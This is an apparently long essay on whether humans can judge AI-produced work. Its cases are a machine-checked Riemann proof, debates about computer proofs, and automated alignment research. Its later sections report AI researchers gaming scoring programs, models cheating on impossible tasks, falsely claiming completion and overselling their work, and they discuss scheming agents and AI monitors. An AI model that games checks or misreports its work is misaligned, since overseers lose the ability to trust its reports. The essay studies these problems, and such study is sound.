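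On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted *grh-lean*, a shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. It has a compact edition of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length, and a more readable edition of about 300,000. By the next day, Rubinstein had confirmed that the compact edition proves identical statements and that six kernels accept it. Most of the original proof's length was therefore unnecessary, but checking it had not required shortening it first.

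The theorem is thus established, but mathematicians are still working out why it is true. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three results from 20 November by how well people had "digested" them, and put this one last. Some object to accepting a proof that people cannot understand, including De Toffoli and Duede in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

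### A human proof of the same theorem

Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a second proposed proof, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), Vakil wrote that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying the draft for months, had given extensive feedback, and thought it was looking good so far. The plan had been to spend another year polishing the text before announcing it.

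*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of various AI models. Nobody had yet established that the problems were fatal, so these reports did not show that AI had done in an afternoon what an expert had failed to do in months. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, warns that ChatGPT often makes errors sound serious when an author can easily fix them. He did not take the AI analyses he had received at face value, though he doubted the manuscript for other reasons. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that an earlier attempt by Masullo to prove the hypothesis had not held up.

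According to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Conrad said on 23 November that the manuscript was still "undergoing major revision" and that experts could not judge the method until the revision was finished. By then, nobody had confirmed the proof or shown that its approach must fail. Lean users had begun to discuss what a formal version would involve.

The formula for the flawed share of accepted work shows why mathematicians could be confident of one proof within a day but had to be cautious about the other. Suppose that 99 of every 100 proposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis are wrong, and that an expert reader rejects 90% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. For every 100 proposals, the reader accepts the one correct proof and about ten wrong ones, so about 91% of the accepted proofs are wrong. A checker that misses one wrong proof in 10,000 lowers that share to about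 1%.

Conrad could judge whether an incomplete argument from Masullo was promising and suggest how to improve it. Lean's kernel cannot do this because it accepts only finished proofs. An AI system that translated the manuscript into Lean might also repair it, as GPT-6 Astra did with the polynomial. The theorem would then have a second formal proof, but readers would still not know whether Masullo's own argument was right.

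### Where the goal cannot be stated formally

Proof checkers can also verify software if somebody writes down exactly what it must do. Con-leche is a good example because its requirement is short and mathematical. It must never accept a theorem that fails in the set-theoretic model, and people can read that requirement without reading the program.

Buzzard's first question also applies here. A company might require a sorting program to return a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list contains nothing out of order, so the company also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. An AI system that has to satisfy a formal specification may well find such an omission before its overseer does. This is another case of optimisation against the judge, but here the flaw is in the specification.

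The specification becomes harder to write for larger programs. "No attacker can read the customers' data" has no formal meaning until somebody defines what an attacker can do. A proof may cover every message that an attacker could send over the network but not an attacker who measures the computer's power consumption or bribes an employee. Engineers can extend the definition when they learn of a new kind of attack, but they cannot use a checker to find out which kinds they have left out.

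"This policy will do good" is even harder to state formally. Suppose an AI system recommends that a city charge people for driving into its centre. A formal version of the claim would need a measure of what is good for the city's residents, a period to measure it over, and a model of how drivers, shops and bus companies will respond. The system could supply all three and prove that, given the model, the average journey becomes 5% shorter. The kernel would be right to accept the proof, but the policy could still do more harm than good.

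The formal version would help somewhat by forcing the system to list every assumption, so the city's officials could argue about those instead of looking for gaps in the reasoning. Mathematicians can hope to replace each of the thirteen hypotheses in Rubinstein's guide with a proof. But an assumption about drivers needs evidence from actual roads, and no proof or traffic count can settle how much a shorter commute should weigh against a shopkeeper's lost customers.

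## Whether a verdict that rests on a tool is still human judgment

Nobody has read all 17 million lines of the original Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Cutts (2026) calculates in *AI is turning math into a science* that reading them at an ordinary speed would take more than 13 working years. People accept the theorem because the proof passed several proof checkers. Have they evaluated the proof, or deferred to the programs?

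The answer affects what an evaluability ceiling allows. If approving whatever a tool approves counts as human evaluation, a developer could call any AI work human-evaluable once a second AI endorsed it, and the ceiling would exclude nothing. If a person has to follow the whole argument, the ceiling excludes the Riemann proof and much of modern physics.

### Four colours and a Martian

Philosophers had a similar argument about a mathematical proof that relied on a computer. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. It would have to contain at least one of 1,936 arrangements of countries (later cut to 1,476). For each arrangement, a computer showed that a map containing it could be reduced to a smaller map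 that also needs five colours, so the supposed smallest map cannot exist.

Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians expect a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person can check it from start to finish, but part of the case for the four-colour theorem was a report that a machine had run a program successfully. He regarded this as experimental evidence and concluded that calling the result a theorem changes the meaning of "proof".

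Tymoczko also imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius named Simon. Simon publishes ordinary proofs at first, but later announces theorems and claims to have verified proofs that are too long to include. The other Martians can reconstruct only some of these proofs, but they accept them all because "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that "by computer" had the same logical form. The difference is that people have good evidence that computers are reliable, although that evidence is about machines rather than the maps in the theorem.

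Swart (1980) replied that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as independent of experience, however people arrive at them, but also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. In 2000, the computer scientist Georges Gonthier set out to verify part of the code behind a later proof of the theorem. Gonthier recalls that success raised the question of whether the formal description of what the code should do was correct. The only solution was to formalise the entire proof, which took until 2005. People who accept the theorem on this basis still can't survey the proof, but they rely on a general proof checker instead of a program written for one theorem.

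### Proof as a message

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), published the same year as Tymoczko's paper, describes a proof as a message. A mathematician tries it out on colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other proofs. Someone may find an error at any of these stages. The paper argues that computer verifications are too long and tedious to go through this process, so people have to believe them "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all".

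The paper's own examples show that the process can be slow. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. An American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results in topology and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. Opinion turned against the Japanese result only when a third group obtained another proof of the American one. Agreement between separate attempts changed people's minds, rather than an understanding of the error.

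DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three authors, returned to the subject in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), after OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. They argue that a Lean check conveys a single bit, verified or not verified. It doesn't explain why the proof takes the approach it does, or teach a student a technique to use elsewhere. They write that an unreadable machine proof does not function as a proof at all. They challenge AI companies to present one important theorem at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the floor.

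The polemic overstates what a reader has to trust by including the language model's reasoning. Lean's kernel checks a proof regardless of how the model found it. The polemic's point about definitions is better. A proof checker can apply a definition but cannot determine whether it covers the objects it should. For example, according to Euler's formula, the number of a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had no definition that excluded such solids, and mathematicians needed about another hundred years of counterexamples and debate to agree on one.

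De Toffoli and Duede object to the Riemann proof for a different reason. They write that people can believe an ordinary proof without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle they can check it themselves. But people can also check a Lean proof themselves, since each step follows a fixed rule. Reading the compact edition of the Riemann proof at Cutts's speed would take about 16 working days, assuming lines of the same length. Someone who read it all might still have no idea why the theorem is true. De Toffoli and Duede's demand that a proof be intelligible is therefore harder to meet than their demand that people be able to check it. According to Cutts, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had said a year earlier that he would not count a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis as a proof.

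### Trust inside science

Scientists would know very little if they had to check everything themselves. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups searched millions of pictures to find the 47 events they wanted. Many of the authors did not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. People who insisted on thinking for themselves about everything would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

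Even critics of computer proofs rely on trust. In *the four color theorem* (2009), Lipton says he tends to believe Appel and Haken's proof partly because he knows Appel's son, who helped with the programming, rather than from first-hand knowledge.

Hardwig adds that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with somebody who has the evidence, a condition the Riemann proof seems to fail. Its chain ends with people like Sutherland, who ran the checkers but had not followed the argument. One reply is to treat a checker as an instrument. The physicists had never seen their particles directly either, only tracks in a bubble chamber. Those tracks count as evidence because physicists know how the chamber produces them and how it can go wrong.

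Cutts writes that mathematicians are used to being "telescope and astronomer in one", and that AI is separating the two. sunshowers argues in *When science communicators spread misinformation* (2026) that this separation is the purpose of a formal system. People can be confident that a statement is valid without understanding its proof if the rules are sound and the program applies them correctly. In *When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023), Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, notes that mathematicians already trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, and suggests that they might trust some software too.

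### How a novice can choose an expert

None of this helps someone decide which expert or instrument to trust. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other;
- agreement from other experts;
- assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials;
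- signs of interests or biases;
- the experts' track records.

A novice can sometimes check an expert's track record. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day to see whether the prediction was right. Agreement is harder to interpret. In Goldman's view, a hundred followers who repeat whatever their guru believes add no support to the guru's opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that this holds in general, and a follower who would have pointed out a mistake does seem to add some. But the proof checker lean4lean copied the official Lean kernel's handling of certain definitions, so its agreement with the kernel could not guard against the bug they shared.

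An AI system's skill in argument is weak evidence that it is reliable, because its training may have rewarded answers that sound convincing. Its developer's assessment may also be biased. People deciding whether to trust the system must therefore rely mainly on its track record and on agreement from independent sources.

### Belief without knowledge

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes claims that Lean has verified but is still dissatisfied. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority" and holds that mathematicians know a result is true only once they have studied it and convinced themselves.

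One of Friedman's examples, borrowed from the mathematician David Bessis, is that a straight line crosses a circle at no more than two points. Someone who tries to picture a third crossing soon sees why there can't be one. Friedman thinks of a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, and Lean as a mechanical version of the sceptic. People who only read Lean's verdict haven't raised any objections or seen them answered.

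Friedman and Hardwig disagree less than they seem to. Both think people can reasonably believe a result they haven't checked, and they differ mainly over whether to call such belief knowledge. Someone deciding whether to use a theorem needs only the reasonable belief, though some authorities deserve to be believed much more than others.

### A checker that people can inspect

Specialists can read Lean's kernel, and it gives the same verdict every time it checks the same proof. Anyone can write a rival version, and someone who finds a bug can demonstrate it with a short example, as Gopinathan did after the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Most users never read the kernel, but they benefit from sceptics being able to read it.

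A community has therefore grown up around the checker, with programmers writing rival kernels, looking for bugs and arguing about definitions, even though few people read the proofs it accepts. De Millo and colleagues predicted that verification would fail because it had no such social process. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, replied that formal verification can support this kind of collaboration. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, adds that AI has strengthened the case for formal verification, because people no longer understand many of the programs that AI agents write for them.

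If someone instead asks a language model whether a proof is correct, nobody can work out from its billions of parameters why it answered as it did. Nesterov (2026) makes the same point in *Can AI truly prove anything?* about neural networks that beat people at chess or tell cats from dogs. The model may answer differently when asked again, and its developer may replace it next month. Anyone who simply accepts its verdict is in much the same position as the Martians who trusted Simon.

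People can still have good reasons to rely on a tool they can't inspect. Chess players trust programs whose evaluations nobody can fully explain, because games end quickly and the programs win them. Frequent, clear results make up for the lack of inspection. When an AI adviser recommends where to build a railway, no such results appear for years.

### Four tests

We can tell judgment from deference by asking what the person would have done if the work had been bad. Someone who judged it would probably have rejected it, while someone who deferred to the tool would have accepted it if the tool did. This suggests four tests.

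The tool should have a good record on cases with known answers. If it rejects all of 300 outputs that contain known flaws, we can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule used for drug trials, that it misses no more than about 1% of such flaws. It should also accept outputs known to be sound, since a tool that rejects everything would catch every flaw. The cases must resemble the real work, and someone other than the tool's maker should choose them. If the tool is an AI adviser, it shouldn't be able to tell that it is being tested.

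**Independent tools agree.** Agreement between tools, like agreement between judges on a panel, is worth little if they tend to miss the same flaws, as two AI systems trained on similar data may well do.

**A person can notice when the tool fails.** A developer can test this by planting flawed outputs with false endorsements from the tool. An overseer who approves 19 of 20 such outputs adds almost nothing to the tool's verdict. In the earlier experiments on AI assistance, people often did worst where the AI was wrong. Nobody can catch a proof checker's failure by reading millions of lines, but a startling verdict, such as a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, gives people a reason to look for a bug.

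**A person chose the question.** Experts had written the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Claude helped to prove it. But suppose a hospital asks an AI adviser for the best way to schedule emergency patients, and the adviser takes "best" to mean the shortest average wait. Treating minor injuries first could minimize the average wait while leaving the most seriously ill patients waiting. A manager who checked only the arithmetic would have let the adviser decide what "best" meant.

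By these tests, the people who checked the Riemann proof judged the statement and the tools, but deferred to the tools on the steps of the proof. That is enough to call their verdict on the theorem human judgment, but not to claim that they understand the proof.

### When one AI vouches for another

Suppose one AI system writes a program, and a person asks a second system to review it, a third whether the second is reliable, and so on. Small doubts about each system add up, as they do over the steps of a long argument. If all the systems learned the same mistake in training, even a hundred endorsements may be no evidence that the program is correct. Hardwig notes that the case for a claim doesn't become stronger when another person learns that an expert has evidence for it. The same applies when another AI system merely passes on an endorsement.

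Ordinary software has a similar problem. A compiler turns readable source code into a program a machine can run. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a back door into the login program. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it inserts the code that does this into that version too. Reading the compiler's source code won't reveal the trick, because the source is clean. DeMillo and Lipton cite this as evidence that formal checking only hides the chain of trust. They also warn that a single false theorem in a shared library could allow people to prove anything.

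David A. Wheeler later developed a way to detect Thompson's trick. Someone compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again. Under suitable conditions, the final program will match the suspect compiler bit for bit if the suspect compiler doesn't contain the trick. If it does, the two will differ unless the unrelated compiler contains a matching trick. The unrelated compiler can have flaws, as long as it is unlikely to fail in the same way as the suspect one.

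People can stop the regress of AI reviewers checking AI reviewers in similar ways. The best way is to ask the AI system for something that a person or a simple tool can check directly, such as a formal proof, a working attack on a program or a quotation to look up, so that nobody has to trust the system. Otherwise, people can record its predictions and wait for the results, or judge a random sample of the work themselves without seeing the system's verdicts. These methods don't provide certainty, but neither does peer review, which relies on editors to vouch for referees and on somebody else to vouch for the editors.

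Sometimes none of these methods is available, because the work can't be formalised, the results come too late and people can't judge even a sample. Adding more AI reviewers would then produce more agreement, but no reason to trust it. A developer with an evaluability ceiling should treat such work as unjudged, even if a person signs the approval.

### What needs understanding

Many uses of a result require only that it be correct. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Michael Rabin then removed this assumption by choosing numbers at random, which introduced a tiny chance of error. Alpöge's Lean proof covers both Riemann's original hypothesis and the generalised one for Dirichlet L-functions, which is all Miller's test needs, so people can now rely on the test without knowing anything about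 the proof. In *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians*, the computer scientist Oded Goldreich similarly separates using a proof to establish a claim from using it to understand the claim, and notes that people use some claims only as tools. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that what matters about mathematics is its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation.

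Thurston (1994) thought that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof arose because people wanted to understand why four colours were enough, and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. Teachers need this kind of understanding, because students ask why a step is necessary and what would happen without it. According to Boston Review, some philosophers say that understanding a proof is the ability to reconstruct its plan, and others say it is a set of skills for reasoning with the proof. Either would help a teacher more than a checker's verdict that the proof is correct.

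People who want to extend a result usually need its ideas as well. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls a theorem that took only a few pages to prove once he had found the right definitions. Those definitions were the real innovation, and they later appeared in a 700-page book. Even an incorrect proof can provide useful ideas, as Kempe's did for Appel and Haken. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Until people know why it is true, they will struggle to adapt a proof of it to other problems. An AI system might adapt the proof for them, but they could then again check the new theorem without understanding it.

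Taking responsibility for a decision requires a different kind of understanding. Terence Tao has asked how comfortable people would be with an AI-made cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a Phase 3 trial, if no human understood how it was found. Hullman (2026) reports in *Verification Is Not Knowledge* that critics replied that a patient with stage 4 cancer would of course welcome it. The patient would have good reason to, since the trial is evidence that the treatment works. But a doctor who prescribes it needs to know which patients took part in the trial and whether this patient resembles them. A regulator who approves it needs to know what the trial measured, which harms it was too small to detect and what evidence would justify withdrawing the approval. The doctor and the regulator can take responsibility for their decisions without following the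 AI system's reasoning, but not if they leave these questions to it.

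## Alignment research: judging work that has no safe test

A regulator can approve an AI-designed drug without understanding the design, because the drug has first been tested on a few hundred patients. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, has no such trial for what matters most, which is how a more capable system will behave once it is deployed and able to do serious harm. A system that would act against its developers might behave perfectly in every test, and the damage might be irreversible by the time it misbehaved. Researchers therefore test substitutes, such as weaker systems or staged situations, and then have to judge how far the results apply to the real case.

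AI systems already do part of this research. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) gives the team's deadline as four years. Leike later moved to Anthropic and reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude was writing almost all of the research code and doing most of the reading of transcripts, which record what a model did in a test.

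### A chain of safety assessments

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute sketch how such a plan might continue. People first confirm that an AI system, Agent 0, is not scheming. Agent 0 then helps them study how to align its successor, Agent 1. Their research produces an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each step is small enough for the previous agent to manage.

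Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent is working against anyone, because the assessment could be convincing and badly wrong. They set aside two other cases. In one, nobody finds a way to align the next agent, but the developer knows this and can stop. In the other, a scheming agent sabotages the research.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

They first distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has a clear test of success. A fuzzy task has no such test, but people may still judge it well. For example, people can recognise a bus in a picture, though nobody can say exactly what makes the picture show a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if people's judgments of it are also systematically wrong.

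Experts can be wrong in this way for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. Physicists abandoned this idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They could correct the error because experiments could show that they were wrong, and the delay did no great harm.

Of the hard-to-supervise tasks in a safety assessment, Bowkis and colleagues consider two especially important. One is deciding how much a result about a stand-in, such as a weaker model's score on an honesty test, reveals about the system being assessed. The other is combining many such results into a single probability. Research on making AI more capable depends less on such judgments, because developers can train a model, measure its performance and try again.

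Even work that looks well specified involves judgement. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, which situations to set up, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to report. A person who sees only the final table of results can't recheck all of these choices. For this reason, a reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* objects to remedies that assume the parts of the work that require judgement can be found and checked separately.

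### Why errors in AI research may be harder to catch

Human researchers also make these mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that people will miss more of them in AI-written work. The most familiar is optimisation against the judge, in which agents trained on human approval will tend to make the errors that reviewers overlook.

Agents may also make mistakes that few human researchers would make, so few reviewers would check for them. For example, an agent that writes a test for scheming might name the file scheming_test.py, and the model under test could see the name and realise that it is being tested. A model may also recognise who wrote a test from cues in the text that are too subtle for reviewers to notice.

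Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes. They can also write far more than people can read, so reviewers have less time for each paper and more chances to miss a link between papers.

The fifth reason is that aligning a system much more capable than people may require arguments people can't follow. Such an argument might depend on unfamiliar concepts, or on patterns an AI system has learned from more data than anyone could read.

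These reasons are not equally well supported. Experiments have shown optimisation against the judge in other kinds of work, but the need for incomprehensible arguments is a prediction. Current systems do make many errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of the time. People could count these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that AI systems oversell their work and play down problems mostly on larger, harder tasks, which also take people the most effort to check.

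### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that has written ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor is not scheming. All ten assume that the *persona selection model*, a theory about why AI assistants behave like humans, is the right way to understand the successor.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the successor is scheming. Each paper reports one test. An agent that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent passes all ten with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. After ten passes, the probability that the successor is scheming is

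0.2 × 0.001 / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8) ≈ 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. The probability that a scheming agent passes all ten is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.101, and the result becomes

0.2 × 0.101 / (0.2 × 0.101 + 0.8) ≈ 2.5%.

The risk is about a hundred times higher than the developer thought. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would only lower it to 2.4%. Passing one more test that does not depend on the theory, and that a scheming agent would pass half the time, would halve it to about 1.2%.

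The developer can make this correction only if somebody has noticed the shared assumption and quantified it. Two papers that use the same technique are easy to spot, but even a careful comparison of every pair of papers can miss other links. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin and a third records whether the coins match, any two of the three results are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so becomes unreliable at the same time.

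Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies sometimes draw networks showing which claims depend on which. This could help with AI too, but people can only draw the links they know about. Asking an agent to pick out a few key papers would make the network smaller, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

### Why smaller questions may not be enough

Debate and amplification are meant to make a hard question easier to judge by breaking it into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions will be fuzzy too. For example, someone may have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to a new agent that nobody has tried to misalign. Experts may disagree about this as much as about the original question. Splitting the question still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how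 often they do in alignment research.

Their other objection is about combining the answers. Suppose a scheming agent must pass ten tests, and people correctly judge that it has a 5% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about one in ten trillion. If passing one test means passing them all, the chance is 5%. The ten answers are the same in both cases, so a method that collects only those answers cannot distinguish the two cases. Debate usually treats a claim as a chain of deductions, in which the conclusion follows if every step holds. A safety assessment instead has to weigh uncertain pieces of evidence that may depend on one another.

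Bowkis and colleagues therefore want researchers to develop oversight methods that track these links. They also suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that convey most of what it contains. Researchers could score the new studies by how well a second agent, given only them, predicts the conclusions of the original papers. People would then have fewer papers to check and fewer links to find. But if the original papers share a false assumption, the second agent could predict their conclusions perfectly and the assumption would go undetected.

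Another approach is to train agents on tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over. An agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may only learn to predict the results of bad tests.

### Starting with what experiments can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful because much alignment research is easier to judge than a final assessment. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides research by how people can evaluate it.

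| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | Did a measured score improve? | Reducing how often a model flatters users |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether a model hides its aims in training |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Deciding which threats a safety plan must cover |

Carlsmith counts Einstein's relativity as normal science because people could test its predictions, even though it was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense. Philosophy and forecasts of the distant future belong in the last row, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith expects people to judge AI-written alignment experiments about as well as they judge physics or biology. The experiments have an advantage over those fields because researchers can look inside a model and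 rerun a test at computer speed.

People can also judge how a piece of work came about. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes a suspect's detailed alibi partly because the suspect seems incapable of inventing so much consistent detail. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. With AI research, people could train a system on problems of difficulty 1, test it on problems of difficulty 2, and use the result to predict how far to trust it at difficulty 3, where they can't check the answers. They could also use tools that reveal what a model is trying to do.

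Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance enable those people to spot them. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce those results with the model's help. Thousands of automated researchers could run such experiments and think of new ones.

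Someone still has to make the final assessment under this order of work. Carlsmith accepts that combining varied evidence into an estimate of risk is partly conceptual, but is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy human-level AI researcher won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. People might then be able to do the remaining conceptual work themselves. This would do little to reassure Bowkis and colleagues, who think human judgment is unreliable at combining the evidence, whoever ran the experiments.

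Scheming would make alignment research harder to judge, since reviewers would have to catch errors that an agent had deliberately hidden. Carlsmith calls getting alignment research from scheming systems very dangerous, and thinks anyone who tries should do so only briefly and with work that people can check thoroughly. Even without scheming, Carlsmith wants developers to slow down enough for the research to be done properly.

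### Leike's case that judging is easier

Leike claims in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that judging academic research, including alignment research, is easier than producing it. His 2022 post *A minimal viable product for alignment* set out the plan for an automated researcher, and one reader objected that choosing strategies because they look promising to reviewers also favours strategies that fool them. Both may be right. A reviewer can probably judge a colleague's paper with less effort than it took to write, since the colleague was trying to get it right. That may not hold if the paper is the most persuasive of a thousand attempts.

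Leike's 2026 argument depends less on people judging fuzzy work. Leike concedes that Anthropic's team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although it focused its oversight research on them for much of 2025. But Leike says researchers can now measure progress in several areas. For example, one AI system can put another into tempting situations, such as an imminent shutdown, while a third grades the second's behaviour. Leike calls this the best available measure of alignment, though very imperfect, and reports large improvements between the Claude models of May and November 2025.

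Leike also argues that people only need to build an AI researcher that is as good as they are and that they trust more than themselves, and never have to check a superintelligence's work. They can read the AI researcher's work because alignment research is their field. If people could eventually work out how to align a superintelligence, so could this researcher.

The weak point is taste, the sense of which questions and results matter. Leike suggests training models on examples of good taste, letting them try many ideas and keep the best, and having them replicate the most interesting results several times. If none of this works, people can keep making these decisions, which take only a small fraction of their research time. But a decision that takes an afternoon can still determine whether a dangerous system is deployed. Replication by copies of one model would also catch random errors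 much better than it would catch a mistaken assumption the copies share.

### When AI systems did the research

Two experiments in 2026 tested AI researchers on alignment problems with measurable results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The score was

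(result with the weak teacher − the teacher's own result) / (result with correct answers − the teacher's own result).

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75, because it recovers 15 of the 20 percentage points between them. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The AI researchers reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

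The AI researchers also cheated in ways that none of the human researchers had predicted. The scoring program accepted unlimited submissions, so an AI researcher could find the correct answer to a question by changing only that answer and seeing whether the score went up. On the programming problems, AI researchers ran the code to find out whether it worked, which made the teacher unnecessary. The team fixed some of these loopholes, and the AI researchers found others.

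The team spent far less time understanding and checking the AI researchers' methods than it would have needed to come up with them, which supports Leike's claim for work of this kind. But the team could not tell from reading alone whether the methods were useful. Of two methods it tried on new subjects, one worked for both mathematics and programming and the other only for mathematics. When the team tried another of the best methods on a production-scale Claude model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect that rewarding results alone will eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify.

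In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten faults in smaller models, including deception and flattery. For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, but the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the AI methods were the best of roughly 150 per fault.

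Checking everything by hand was impractical, so each AI researcher had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results. One AI monitor compared the paper with the code, and another searched the records for cheating afterwards. The second monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly repeated runs in the hope of a lucky score, but it may have missed other cases. The AI researchers, the monitors, and the auditor and judge in the main behavioural tests were all Claude models, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of shared origin.

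The study also gives a small example of how hard it is to combine evidence. Each method had to pass a check that it had not damaged the model's general abilities. On a test of following instructions, scores fell for all ten of the reported methods, in several cases by about 10 points. Each method still passed, because a drop of that size, taken alone, could be chance. If rises and falls were equally likely and the ten results were independent, the chance of all ten falling would be about 1 in 1,000. The results aren't fully independent, because they share the same questions and some of the same models, but together they suggest a real decline that the individual checks missed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check could only rule out a collapse.

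In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is a small-scale example of one agent aligning the next. But people had already chosen the faults and the measure, and neither experiment tested how well reviewers judge research without such a measure.

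### Who could judge a safety assessment?

One researcher can understand a single AI-written method, as Wen and Qiu's team did. To judge a whole assessment, the same person would have to weigh perhaps hundreds of papers and notice what they have in common. Practice would not help much, because nobody can safely learn by wrongly approving agents.

A panel could divide the reading, but Carlsmith notes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. The panel members may also share the theory that all the papers assume, in which case adding more members like them adds little independent judgment. A developer would do better to add a few people who reject the theory and ask them which results would still hold without it.

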